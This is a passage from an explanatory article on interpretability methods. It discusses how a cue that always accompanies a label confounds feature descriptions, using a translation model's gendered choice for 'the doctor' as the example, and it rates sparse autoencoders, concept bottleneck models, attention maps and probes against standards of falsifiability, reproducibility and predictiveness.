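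Their main example is a translation model. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor", and the model chooses the masculine *el*. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron, a single unit of the network, is active whenever the model chooses *el*. Two descriptions of this neuron fit every example equally well. It could represent doctors, which would mean that the model infers gender from the profession, or it could represent men, in which case its activity is no evidence of bias.

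When a cue accompanies the label throughout the data, the reader therefore has the same difficulty as the model in telling them apart. Marks and colleagues partly avoided this problem in SHIFT by reading their features on a large, general collection of text, where some nurses are men. Had they looked only at the biographies in the training data, they could not have told a feature for women from a feature for nurses.

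Lee and colleagues propose three standards for a description that people can rely on:

- It should be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong. Developers need this to repair a known fault, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have found the cause.
- It should be reproducible, which means that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and that the description still holds when the inputs change. This matters most when the model's answers look fine and only the description suggests a fault.
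- It should be predictive, meaning that it tells people in advance how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

They then rate sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models like those that Enouen and Galhotra tested, attention maps, and probes. Attention maps show which words a model uses when it processes another word. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from the network's activity.

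| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not experimental results, and are probably too coarse for any particular study. UNMASK does well on the first standard because its edits could refute a proposed pattern, and they refuted four of the ten in RoBERTa. CAFT's prediction about data with the cue reversed was correct for the pronouns but not for every pair of questions.

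But the CAFT researchers could check their prediction only because they had made the reversed data themselves. A developer who reads a feature as "doctor" would have to make similar data, which may take little work for one suspected cue. A few sentences about female doctors and a few about men who aren't doctors would be enough to tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men.
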